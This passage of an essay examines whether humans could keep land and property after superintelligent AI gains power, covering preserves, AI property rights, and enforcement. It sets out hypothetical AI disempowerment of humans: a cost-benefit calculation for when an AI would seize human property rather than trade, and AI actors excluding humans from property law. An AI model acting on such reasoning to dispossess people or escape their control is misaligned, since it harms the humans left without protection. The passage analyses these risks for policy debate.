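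One commenter replied that zoning laws already keep most inhabited places much as they are. Another expected early superintelligence to need at most 1% of the Earth's surface, and probably far less, which would make the preserves easy to grant. The need for maintenance is a good objection to preserving Paris but a weaker one to preserving the human habitat, since people can live near an overgrown park. The scenario's lack of campaigners matters more, because governments have often removed protection from land that industry wanted.

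Protecting 99% of the land also wouldn't limit heat from energy use. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. If energy use grew as much, it would reach 4,000 terawatts, more than twice the amount that would warm the Earth by about 0.7 degrees. Industry might use energy more efficiently by then, and most of it moves into space in the scenario. But the limits on robots and chips would limit warming more than the boundaries of the preserves would.

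Humans make all these rules while they are still in charge. Around 2040, once humans are very confident that they can trust the AI systems, they give the systems final control over things like nuclear weapons. Human governments still set everyday policy. From then on, the preserves would depend on AI systems keeping the rules, either because they wanted to or because people had built them to.

Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He thinks humans and AI systems working together on safety would probably reach wrong answers. But he thinks trying it might produce enough warning signs to persuade governments to stop building superintelligence altogether.

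### Whether AI systems would respect human property

Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AI systems will share their values. *Prefer Law to Values* compares a future full of far more capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. A British pensioner in Portugal may have no skills that anyone there wants to pay for. Even if the Portuguese don't love him, he only needs them to leave his savings alone, which they generally do because they rely on the same banks and courts. Hanson expects human savings to buy a comfortable life in such a rich universe.

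*The case for AI property rights* gives a reason why even unkind AI systems might behave like this. People respect property largely because they expect others to, much as they drive on the same side of the road as everyone else. The post points out that hunter-gatherers often force successful hunters to share their meat, so tolerance of great wealth is not simply part of human nature. AI actors, too, would need to know who owned which mine. If they robbed the weakest owners, the next weakest might fear being next, and even the strongest might expect newer systems to overtake them.

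Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and AI systems each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They would give AI systems more to lose by letting them own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems could then make many small, profitable trades and would want to keep making them. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little.

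Their argument depends on how much trade with humans is worth. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the idea that robbery seems worthwhile if the property is worth more to the robber, after the cost of taking it, than anything its owner would produce with it. Suppose an AI actor could gain 100 units by seizing human property, or earn 10 a year by trading with the owners. If it has no preference for having things sooner, it does better to trade as long as it expects the trade to last more than ten years. If human work later became less useful and trade earned only 1 a year, the trade would have to last more than a century.

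AI actors could also keep property law for themselves and exclude humans. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. This made settlers' property safer, because a buyer with a government title no longer had to fear that someone else had bought the same land from a tribe. The ruling weakened the rights of the people already living there without making settlers fear that they would lose theirs next, because everyone could see who was excluded. AI actors could distinguish themselves from humans just as clearly.

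Hanson's advice in *Seek Peace, Not Values* is meant to make such a line harder to draw. He wants humans and robots to live mixed together, share many interests, and use the same institutions to keep the peace. If people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies, for example, an attack on human shareholders might frighten the AI shareholders too. This seems worth trying, but AI systems could probably still tell which accounts belonged to humans.

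Property law might not save the human habitat even if AI actors obeyed it perfectly, because owning land doesn't give a farmer the right to a particular temperature. People could pay AI actors to limit the heat they produce, but, as with donations to wildlife conservation, each person would be tempted to let others pay.

### Protection by right or by favour

Even if AI systems spared the human habitat, humans might have no way to enforce that protection. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to this kind of dependence in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, using Philip Pettit's idea that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives at will. A slave whose kind master never gives him an order is still a slave, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. Similarly, people who lived well only because a superintelligent AI was kind to them would be its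 pets. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

Being a well-kept pet would still be much better than starving, so his argument gives no reason to refuse kindness. But it also points to a practical danger, because the kindness would last only as long as the giver wanted.

People who live in or near wildlife parks have experienced this. In 1959 the British colonial government moved Maasai herders out of the Serengeti to make way for a national park, and promised they could live in neighbouring Ngorongoro. In recent years the Tanzanian government has pressed them to leave Ngorongoro too, arguing that it has too many people and cattle.

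The San of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve had more success in court. Botswana, which came first in the ranking for conserving large animals, had removed most of them from the reserve by 2002. In 2006 the High Court ruled that the government had taken their land unlawfully. The government then let only the people named in the case return without a permit, and refused to let them reopen a well until another court overruled it in 2011.

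The San's right took a long time to help them and covered too few people, but it worked without the government's sympathy because the government would obey judges' orders, even reluctantly. For humans to have a similar right against AI actors, somebody would have to be strong enough to enforce it and willing to do so even when the other AI actors wanted the land.
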